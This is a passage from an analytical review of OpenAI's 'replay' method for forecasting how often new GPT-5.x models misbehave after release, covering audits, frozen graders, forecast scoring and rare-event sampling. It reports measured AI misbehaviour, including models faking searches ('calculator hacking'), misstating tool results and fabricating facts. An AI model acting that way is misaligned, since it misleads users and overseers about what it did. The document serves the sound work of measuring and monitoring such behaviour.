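The calculator hacking result is encouraging, but one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate at catching new misbehaviours. An audit that caught only half of them would still pass this test half the time.

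Calculator hacking was also easy to find because the auditor had many examples. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's forecasts. With a much rarer behaviour, the auditor might have had to recognize the problem from two or three examples among hundreds of thousands of replies.

The result is also retrospective. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they checked whether the audit would find it, so they knew which reports to take seriously. Before a release, a reviewer would have to pick out the same report from any false alarms and harmless oddities without that knowledge.

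There is also no complete list of what the audit should have found. Williams and colleagues say calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment they are aware of in this traffic, and a behaviour that nobody has noticed can't be counted as a miss. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, which could mean that GPT-5.4 had no new misbehaviour or that the audit could not detect it. They assumed, but did not test, that the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

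A developer could get better evidence by hiding known misbehaviours from the auditor. For example, the developer could remove ten of OpenAI's 20 categories from the auditor's list of known problems, then measure how many of the ten the auditor rediscovered and how common a behaviour had to be before the auditor detected it.

### Freezing the graders and making a forecast

After the audit, the developer adds any new misbehaviours to its list and fixes the grader instructions for every category. In the example, OpenAI's grader for calculator hacking flags the reply about the phone contract, which adds one to the count. Graders for other categories, such as harassment and fabricated facts, don't flag it.

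The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flagged, with a small adjustment. If the grader flags K replies out of N, Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). For a sample of 100,000 replies, this gives about 12.5 per 100,000 if 12 are flagged and about 0.5 per 100,000 if none are. Without the adjustment, the forecast when no replies are flagged would be zero, which would mean that the misbehaviour can never happen, and no finite sample can support that claim. A forecast of zero would also make it impossible to express the error as a multiple of the true rate.

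The grader instructions have to stay fixed so that the forecast and the later measurement count the same thing. OpenAI's graders have changed over time, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on Challenging Prompts. The published scores came from older graders and were not comparable with those of later models.

Williams and colleagues also registered their forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, 2026, the day after they filed the revision. This protects the revised forecasts from hindsight, but they are still not a fair test of whether replay helps with release decisions, because a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the original forecasts.

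### Measuring again after release

If the developer releases the model, it samples real conversations with that model and runs the same graders on the replies, without needing to regenerate any. It no longer uses the woman's conversation. Other people ask GPT-5.1 what a car lease or a gym membership will cost, and the grader counts how often the model pretends to search for the answer. Williams and colleagues took these measurements for GPT-5.4 between 7 and 21 days after release.

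They judge the forecasts by auditing the real conversations for important misbehaviour missing from the list, checking whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and comparing the predicted rates with the measured ones. The last test is the hardest to pass, because a forecast can get the direction right and still be wrong by a large factor.

A close match between the rates before and after release shows that the replayed conversations resembled real use in the respects that the graders measure, but the graders could still be inaccurate. If a grader misses half of all calculator hacking, it will probably do so both before and after release, and the two rates will match even though both are too low.

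When the rates disagree, the developer can replay the released model on prefixes from that model's own real conversations. These prefixes match the model's actual use, so any gap too large to be chance must come from differences between the replay setting and the live product. Williams and colleagues used this comparison to trace their largest error, a severe underestimate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, mainly to the replay setting.

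Some forecasts can never be tested this way. If a forecast alarms the developer enough to retrain the model, nobody finds out how the original version would have behaved in use. The developer will therefore learn more about the accuracy of its reassuring forecasts than about the accuracy of those that led it to change its plans.

### What a developer builds once and what it repeats

OpenAI describes the infrastructure for replay as a one-time cost, but it revised the pipeline after building the first version. Williams and colleagues thank four people for help with an intermediate version, and twelve others and OpenAI's wider Safety Engineering team for support in improving the pipeline. In June 2026, OpenAI was still working to make it easier to run.

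A developer has to build these parts once, then maintain them as the product changes:

- software that finds eligible conversations, respects users' data settings and removes identifying information
- a sampler that picks user messages at random and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message
- a copy of the live product, with the same system prompt and tools, in which a candidate model can reply
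- an automated auditor, with rules for deciding whether a behaviour is new
- a validated grader for each known misbehaviour
- a way to run the same graders on real conversations after release

At each release, it has to:

- draw a fresh sample of prefixes, after checking whether changes in privacy rules affect which conversations it may use
- update the copy of the product, and test it by replaying the current model on its own conversations
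- generate and grade a new set of replies, often hundreds of thousands of them
- run the audit and have someone review what it finds
- write and validate a grader for each new misbehaviour
- fix the graders and record the forecasts before the release decision
- measure the real rates after release and investigate the largest errors
- keep eligible conversations with the new model as prefixes for testing the next one

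## Which prompts better predict behaviour after release

Williams and colleagues compared replay's forecasts with what happened after the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the first two in retrospect. The comparison covered 20 categories of misbehaviour per release, or 60 forecasts in total.

Replay was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become much more or much less common. But across all 20 categories, its forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no more accurate than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's.

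### The two baselines

Eleven of the categories concern disallowed content, such as harassment, hate and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts, misstating what a tool returned or claiming to work in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded all of them.

One baseline is Challenging Prompts, which covers nine of the content categories. To predict a direction, the researchers simply checked whether GPT-5.4 failed on more of these prompts than GPT-5.2 had. To predict a rate, they fitted this line for each category to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

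log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of Challenging Prompts on which a model failed, and q is how often it misbehaved in real traffic. If α is 1, doubling x doubles the forecast for q. If α is close to 0, x hardly affects the forecast.

The other baseline assumes that the new model's rate will match the previous model's. If GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in about 18 of every 100,000 replies, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is the same. This method covers all 20 categories and requires almost no extra work from a developer who already measures behaviour after release. It is hard to beat because replay can only improve the forecast if it provides information that the previous model's record does not.

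### How the forecasts were scored

Multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and the real rate, divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 20 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error of 2x. Because the error is a ratio, it can be compared across categories whose rates range from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000.

For their statistical tests, Williams and colleagues used a likelihood score, which measures how probable the observed count would be if the forecast were exactly right. GPT-5.4's real rate for hate was 39.0 per 100,000. A forecast of 25.1 makes that result unlikely, but a forecast of 17.9 makes it much more unlikely and so gets a worse score. If the grader flags K replies out of N and the forecast is p, the score is:

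−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest score of all.

The likelihood score gives common misbehaviours much more weight than rare ones. When a forecast is half the true rate, the penalty is about ten times as large for a behaviour that occurs 100 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 10 times. The score also penalizes a forecast of double the true rate more than a forecast of half, although an underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake before a release.

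### Predicting whether a misbehaviour will rise or fall

Challenging Prompts covers nine categories, which gives 27 changes over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). The gap was smaller over all 27 changes, where replay was right on 20 and Challenging Prompts on 16. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

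Of the five large changes that only replay got right, three were in extremism and two were in help with violent wrongdoing. Every model had a perfect score on the Challenging Prompts for extremism, and the researchers counted each of these ties as a miss. That is fair, but these misses reflect the saturation of one small test more than a general weakness of difficult prompts. Without extremism, replay's lead falls to 9 against 7 out of 10 for large changes, and to 17 against 16 out of 24 overall. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method got 7 of 9 directions right.

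A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, only how large a change replay predicts. By the published rates, replay predicted a change of at least that size in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. In the other 15, where it predicted a smaller change, it got the direction right in 10. A large predicted change therefore deserves attention, while a small one is weak evidence of the direction.

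Replay made two wrong predictions of a large change, both for GPT-5.2 and both falsely reassuring. It predicted that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but the real rate rose by about a quarter. It also predicted a large fall in depictions of violence, but the real rate hardly moved.

### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5x for replay, but the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

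For GPT-5.4, replay did little better than the previous-rate baseline, which carries GPT-5.2's rates forward. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5x, calculated from the published rates. Their correlations with the real rates are 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the baseline. Some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. The previous model's rates do this because these differences tend to persist from one model to the next.

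The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 real rate | Replay forecast | Challenging Prompts forecast | GPT-5.4 real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | None | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | None | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | None | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | None | 32.1 |
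| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The best evidence for replay is its forecast for lying about tools. The real rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of it. OpenAI could not have predicted the increase from either baseline, because Challenging Prompts do not cover this category and the previous-rate baseline never predicts a change.

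Calculator hacking is the strongest evidence against relying on replay. It also became more than three times as common, but replay predicted a steep fall, giving an estimate 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Replay had a better likelihood score than the previous-rate baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A significance test gave p = 0.66, so a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two-thirds of the time if the two methods were equally good.

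The average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours, so it doesn't show that replay is useless. It would favour replay if fabricated facts were left out, and would be much worse for replay if lying about tools were left out instead. One release with 20 categories is too little evidence to settle which prompts predict better.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed most. Its multiplicative error was smaller than the previous-rate baseline's in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes are the ones developers most need to know about. However, selecting these 11 categories favours replay, because the baseline forecasts no change and so must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them.

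Replay also predicted rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047 for the average score). About three-quarters of its net advantage came from sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing. In both categories, converting test scores to rates was a problem.

GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the real rate. For sexual content, earlier models with worse test scores had lower rates in real traffic, so the fitted line sloped downwards. GPT-5.4's test score was worse than GPT-5.2's, which correctly suggested a rise, but the line forecast a large fall. The forecast errors therefore reflect the use of a line fitted to three points as much as they reflect the Challenging Prompts.

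### Hate and harassment

Replay correctly predicted that hateful content would increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it underestimated the new rate. In replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, GPT-5.2 produced hateful content at a rate of 14.3 per 100,000, and GPT-5.4 did so at 25.1. The real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, about 1.6 times the replay estimate for GPT-5.4.

Challenging Prompts also predicted the right direction, with failures rising from 2.1% of prompts for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4. But it forecast the size of the change poorly, because past test scores had not tracked real use. GPT-5.2 had failed far fewer test prompts than GPT-5 (2.1% against 11.7%), yet its failure rate in real traffic was higher. The fitted line was therefore almost flat, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 18.6, close to GPT-5.2's real rate and 2.1x too low.

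For harassment, replay underestimated the rate even when GPT-5.2 was replayed on its own conversations, giving 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5 in replay, which predicted a slight fall. The real rate instead rose to 63.4, about 1.7 times the predicted rate.

The Challenging Prompts forecast for harassment, 47.6, was closer to the actual rate than the replay forecast. The previous-rate baseline was the closest, too low by a factor of 1.1. Both baselines use real rates from earlier models, while the replay forecast comes entirely from simulated replies, so it will be too low if harassment is rarer in those replies than in real ones.

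A developer could try to correct for this by multiplying the old model's real rate by the change that replay predicts. That would give about 54 for harassment (56.0 × 36.5/37.6) and about 31 for hate, both better than the original forecasts. But across the nine categories, the correction would have improved only four forecasts and made most of the others worse. Such corrections are also easier to think of once the real rates are known.

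### Forecasts made before release

The strength of the evidence depends on which version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts one uses. Williams and colleagues revised the forecasts after release and corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. Their June version reports the results at each stage.

| Stage | Categories where replay beat the previous rate | p | Categories where replay beat Challenging Prompts | p |
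|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts, after improvements to the pipeline | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a test that assumes the two methods are equally good, so each category's difference in score is equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories give 512 possible combinations of winners. In 24 of them, the average difference would favour replay at least as much as the observed one, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

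Both final corrections weakened the case for replay. One fixed a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other changed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7, because the wrong figure had made the previous-rate baseline look much worse. Publishing these corrections makes the study more credible. But because the researchers made them after seeing the outcomes, they say the result against Challenging Prompts should not be called confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

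The March forecasts matter most for judging replay as a guide to release decisions, but with p = 0.13 they are only weak evidence that replay is better. Their timing is also slightly unclear. Williams and colleagues say they registered the forecasts before the release, but they also say the measurement window opened on March 12, seven days after deployment, which implies a release on March 5, the date on the system card. A day's difference would matter little to the forecasts' validity, since the window had not yet opened.

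OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 contains another set of replay forecasts, which did worse. They got the direction of change right for only 4 of the 11 content categories, judged against the rates that the study later reported. For example, they predicted that hate would fall from about 27 to 20 per 100,000, but it more than doubled. On the nine categories that both methods cover, the replay forecasts got 4 directions right, while the Challenging Prompts scores in the same card got 7.

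The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its pipeline between the card and the study. For GPT-5.2, the rate for sexual content is about 60 per 100,000 in the card and 89 in the study. Still, it is worrying that the rates in the study were higher than forecast for 10 of the 11 categories. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than its forecasts, because the forecasts ignored its other safeguards.

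OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to check for serious deterioration, and concluded that "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour were unlikely. It did not define the phrase. In later measurements, hate and emotional reliance more than doubled, and extremism rose more than fivefold from a very low rate. The revised pipeline did better, correctly predicting 7 of 9 directions of change, but its forecasts came too late to influence the release.

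### Hand-written prompts and other developers

The study compares a representative sample of real prompts with real prompts selected for difficulty. It does not measure how well hand-written prompts predict behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues assume that hand-written prompts would do no better than Challenging Prompts, which is plausible but untested. They also had no adversarial baseline for the nine categories outside disallowed content, where replay had its best and worst results.

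The GPT-5.4 system card provides a little evidence about how well invented conversations predict behaviour after release. GPT-5.4 scored better than GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In real traffic, self-harm failures became less common, but failures in the other two categories became more common. Replay was no better here, since its forecasts for all three were close to or below GPT-5.2's real rates, except for a small overestimate for self-harm. The simulated tests and the study are not quite comparable, because the tests counted failures anywhere in a conversation while the study graded single replies.

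One reason to expect poor forecasts from hand-written prompts is that they may not measure what they are meant to. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes this argument about attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a model to comply with a harmful request. It argues that the test prompts often fail to represent the harmful requests they are meant to stand for, and that some are not really harmful. A model that answers those harmless prompts would get a bad score without having done anything wrong. The paper criticises how researchers measure safety under attack, but the same problem would affect any forecast based on the scores.

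A hand-built test may still be useful for choosing between models, as it was in OpenAI's study of how coding agents respond to warnings. The study covered one kind of behaviour, so a developer would have to check whether such tests are also useful for others.

OpenAI also built every part of the forecasting study, including the models, the graders, the replay pipeline and the measurements of real traffic. Outsiders cannot check the results without the private conversations, and no other developer appears to have independently replicated them as of October 2026. The forecasts cover only successive models from one family, which often behaved much like their predecessors. If a new model were very different, the previous model's rate might be less useful for prediction and replay might be more useful, but prefixes from the old model might also be less representative.

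Press coverage tends to make the result sound more general than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that replay was right 92% of the time and "standard tests" 54%, but doesn't mention the previous-rate baseline. The 92% figure also combines results from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed only in retrospect.

Another developer could run a better comparison at modest extra cost. Before each release, it could record forecasts from replay, from its existing adversarial tests and from the previous model's rates, and score all three against the same post-release measurements. Including hand-written tests for deception would fill the largest gap in OpenAI's study. The developer would need several releases to learn much, because each release adds only one result per category.

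## How much more compute improves the estimates

A developer can replay more conversations before each release, but it cannot speed up the arrival of new releases. How much the extra conversations help depends mainly on the expected number of failures, which is the failure rate p multiplied by the number of replayed conversations N. For example, a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 should turn up about 10 times in 200,000 conversations, which is roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations Williams and colleagues had when they forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour.

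### Seeing a failure at least once

If each reply has probability p of showing a failure, the chance that N replies all avoid it is (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. To have a 95% chance, the developer would need to replay 30 million conversations.

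When the grader flags nothing, the same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the expected number of failures is three, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. A clean sample of N conversations therefore rules out failure rates above 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a sample of 200,000 conversations contains no failures, the real rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000, which would mean 15,000 failures a day on a service with a billion daily messages. The half-count adjustment that Williams and colleagues use would give a forecast of only 0.25 per 100,000 from the same sample. A developer should report the upper limit alongside the forecast, because the forecast alone is more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

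### Measuring a rate

The number of failures varies by chance from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of about √(Np) when failures are rare. Dividing by the expected number, Np, gives the relative standard error:

relative standard error ≈ 1/√(Np)

With 100 expected failures, the estimate will typically be off by about 10%. Halving the error takes four times as many conversations.

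| Real rate per 100,000 | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Conversations for a 30% standard error | Conversations for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 3,700 | 33,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 37,000 | 330,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 220,000 | 2 million |
| 0.5 | 600,000 | 2.2 million | 20 million |
| 0.01 | 30 million | 110 million | 1 billion |

More compute would do little to improve the estimates for OpenAI's most common categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 300 of every 100,000 replies, and 200,000 conversations are enough to measure that rate to within about 4%. Compute matters more at rates of around 5 per 100,000, where the same sample gives a standard error of about 30%. For much rarer failures, plain sampling becomes impractical. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that measuring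 a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% would take about 100 billion runs.

A developer with enough compute for more replies should use new conversations before generating several replies to each old one. Some conversations are far more likely than others to provoke a failure, and repeated replies to the same conversations do not show whether the sample has too many or too few of the failure-prone ones. Once a developer has used all its eligible conversations, extra replies still help, but only by reducing the noise from randomness in the model's output.

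### Comparing two models

Detecting a change between two models takes more data than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that one model's failure rate is r times the other's, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. If it replays the same number of conversations with each model, the number of failures it needs to expect from the model with the lower rate is about:

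(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For a change of 1.5x, the formula gives about 80 failures. If the lower rate is 5 per 100,000, the developer needs 1.6 million conversations per model. A doubling takes about 25 failures, or 500,000 conversations per model.

With 200,000 conversations per model, a developer can reliably detect a 1.5x change only if the lower of the two rates is at least 40 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's real rate was that high in only 8 of OpenAI's 20 categories. Replay can still predict the direction of a smaller or rarer change correctly, but the developer will often be unable to tell whether it did so by chance.

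Replaying the same prefixes with both models may reduce how many are needed. If some prefixes make both models fail, those failures cancel out, so the comparison is less noisy than it would be with a separate sample for each model.

### How rare a new misbehaviour an audit can find

Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a new misbehaviour their audit could find. They assumed that the audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new types. They allowed at most a 5% chance that any sufficiently common type would appear fewer than ten times.

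Dividing the 5% among the ten types allows each a 0.5% chance of falling short. A type must occur about 20 times on average for the chance of nine or fewer occurrences to be 0.5%. For a sample of 700,000 conversations, the threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

The result depends much more on the auditor's sensitivity than on the number of possible new types. Allowing for 100 types raises the required average from 20 occurrences to about 24, while an auditor that can recognize a new problem from a single example would need an average of only 5.3. That improvement in sensitivity would help about as much as replaying nearly four times as many conversations.

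The threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 applies to the audit after release, because the 700,000 conversations were real ones with GPT-5.4. Before release, Williams and colleagues had only about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, which gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000 under the same assumptions. On a service with a billion daily messages, a new misbehaviour could occur tens of thousands of times a day and still be too rare for the pre-release audit to find reliably.

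OpenAI's stated limit is much lower, at 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. OpenAI does not explain the figure, but at that rate a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain one failure on average. A developer with a sample of that size has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate is 100%.

The two limits are compatible because they apply to different tasks. A grader that looks for one known misbehaviour can count a single case, while the audit needs enough cases to notice a problem that nobody has described. But OpenAI's sample was too small to measure a rate of 1 in 200,000 well. A standard error of 30% of the rate would have required about 2.2 million conversations.

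### Error that remains in a larger sample

These formulas assume that the replayed replies are a fair sample of what the model will do after release. If a misbehaviour is half as common in replay as in the live product, a larger sample will estimate the replay rate more precisely, but that rate will still be half the live one.

Sampling noise explains only some of the errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. If each forecast used about 200,000 conversations and each later measurement about 700,000, then the gap between the two was too large to be plausibly due to noise in roughly nine of the 20 categories, including the five with the largest errors. Noise alone would produce about one such gap on average.

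To find where the rest of the error came from, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each category:

- A: GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, which gave the forecast
- B: GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from its own conversations, replayed after release
- C: GPT-5.4's original replies in the live product

B and C differ only in the setting, so the gap between them measures environment error. A and B differ only in the source of the prefixes, so the gap between them measures prefix shift. Both gaps also include some sampling noise.

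The full error is the product of the two parts:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

Errors from different sources can cancel. If the old prefixes double the estimated rate and the replay setting halves it, the forecast will be exactly right even though neither was realistic. A developer who checks only the final forecast would not know that the next one could be four times too high or too low if both errors were in the same direction.

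The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Replay estimated a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, or about three flagged replies in 200,000, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, which would have produced about 70. The error came mainly from the replay setting, so with ten times as much compute, replay would have found about 30 flagged replies and given the same wrong forecast with a smaller margin of error.

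This kind of error can also undermine an audit. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, three examples would have been far fewer than the ten that Williams and colleagues assumed their audit needed. At the real rate, the audit would have had more than enough.

If the replay setting had been perfect, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5x. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, and say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict how users' habits will change. However, the 2.5x figure comes from one release in a series of similar models, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that replay would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

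Replaying the current model on its own conversations can reveal environment error before the next release. The underestimate of harassment in GPT-5.2, for example, also appears in the two models before it:

| Model | Replayed on its own conversations, per 100,000 | Real rate, per 100,000 | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 32.0 | 1.2x |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 2.1x |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.5x |

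The second of these results would give a developer good reason to distrust a low forecast for harassment. The check is less useful for problems that depend on how the new model tends to behave. If the current model rarely uses the browser for arithmetic, a replay with that model may not reveal that the simulated browser makes calculator hacking less likely.

A simple formula shows when these other errors start to matter more than sample size. If b is the natural logarithm of the factor by which replay is systematically wrong, the typical total error on the same logarithmic scale is about:

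√(1/(Np) + b²)

If a misbehaviour has a rate of 5 per 100,000 and the systematic error is 1.5x (so b is about 0.41), the typical total error is about 1.7x with 200,000 conversations and still 1.5x with 20 million. Sampling error equals systematic error at about six expected failures, and beyond about 25, more compute barely improves the forecast. The developer would then do better to spend money on making the replay setting more realistic. Grading more replies also doesn't remove the grader's false positives.

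### Favouring conversations that are likely to go wrong

A developer can estimate the rate of rare failures more precisely with the same compute by oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results. This is stratified sampling if the developer divides the conversations into groups and samples each separately.

Suppose a classifier that uses little compute marks 1% of conversations as risky. The candidate model fails in 50 of every 100,000 risky conversations and almost never in the others, so its overall failure rate is about 0.5 per 100,000. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about one failure.

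The developer instead replays 100,000 risky conversations and 100,000 others. It finds about 50 failures, all in the risky group. Since that group makes up 1% of traffic, the developer multiplies its failure rate by 0.01 and gets the correct overall rate of 0.5 per 100,000. The standard error is about 14%, and random sampling would need 10 million replays to match it. The classifier still has to process about 10 million conversations to find 100,000 risky ones, so the method saves money only if classifying a conversation costs much less than replaying it.

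The method also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the model has a second kind of failure that occurs in 0.5 of every 100,000 conversations the classifier considers safe, which brings the real overall rate to about 1 per 100,000. The sample of 100,000 supposedly safe conversations has a 61% chance of containing no failures, and the estimate will then be half the real rate. If one failure does appear, it is weighted by the 99% of traffic the classifier considers safe, which raises the estimate to about 1.5 per 100,000. The developer therefore needs to keep a substantial random sample of the conversations that look safe.

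### Making the model more likely to fail

A related method, importance sampling, can make failures more common by changing the model instead of the prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers at New York University and Columbia University built unsafe versions of models by adjusting their internal activations. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and gave each harmful reply a weight:

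weight = probability of the reply from the original model / probability of the reply from the unsafe model

If the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 10, each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless replies counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate.

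On tests of misuse and misalignment, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. However, the researchers tested it on fixed sets of prompts, with fairly small models that did not reason before replying. It also requires the model's weights, which most outside auditors don't have.

Their results also show how much the choice of prompts matters. When another model reworded harmful requests without trying to get around the tested model's refusals, the probability of a harmful reply sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

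Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of much rarer events by training the model's weights to make an event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after counting the compute used for training.

That figure comes from a test of how likely a model was to output a particular token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately by other means. They used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, with 128 samples per estimate, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That accuracy is impressive for events so rare, but the estimates are much less precise than "800 times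 as efficient" might suggest.

Long replies make importance sampling harder. The weight of a reply is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models accumulate, and a few replies can dominate the estimate. The trained model may also learn one easy way to produce the failure and miss others, which makes the estimate too low in most runs. Both problems would be serious for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

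### Working towards rare failures in stages

Another method only requires sending prompts to a model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs, which waste computing resources. They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest replies. They then generated variations on those prompts, discarded any whose replies fell below the new minimum length, and repeated the process. With each completed stage, the probability of a reply reaching the minimum length falls tenfold.

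For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the minimum length rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243. About 23% of the final set of prompts produced replies of at least 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.33 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply.

The prompts behind this estimate were strings of tokens that Eshra and colleagues generated with the help of a separate small language model. Choosing a different small model could change the estimate by up to a hundredfold. The researchers say their probabilities are not estimates of prevalence in deployment.

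The method would also be hard to combine with replay. It needs failures to be scored by degree, so that researchers can work towards the worst ones, but OpenAI's graders record only whether a failure occurred. It also needs many slight variations on each prompt. A developer could write variations on a real conversation, but the variations would not be a random sample of what users typed.

### Extrapolating beyond the sample

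A developer can also use near-failures in one sample to predict failures in a larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, even if the model usually refused. They used the ten highest probabilities to fit a line showing how the highest probability, on a transformed scale, rises with the number of queries. They then extended the line to forecast the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

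Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the real value. That could be accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but it is far too imprecise to predict whether a rate will rise by half.

Extrapolation relies on future queries resembling the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues generated both sets of queries in the same way, and they acknowledge that they did not study changes in what users ask. They also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had evaluated, so forecasts for billions of messages would depend on the line continuing well beyond the range they checked.

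### No published curve for replay

Neither Williams et al. nor the four papers on rare failures include a graph of replay's forecast error against the number of conversations replayed.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* plots error against sample size, with error measured relative to 10,000 ordinary samples from the same model and prompts. The graphs therefore show how fast sampling noise falls, but cannot show the effects of an unrealistic replay setting or a change in what users ask.

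A larger sample may improve the estimates less than expected. When Jones and colleagues increased their evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000, their average error in forecasting the share of queries that would routinely produce harmful outputs fell only from about 6.9x to 5.8x. But they forecast only behaviour too rare to appear in the evaluation set, so the larger sets left them with harder cases.

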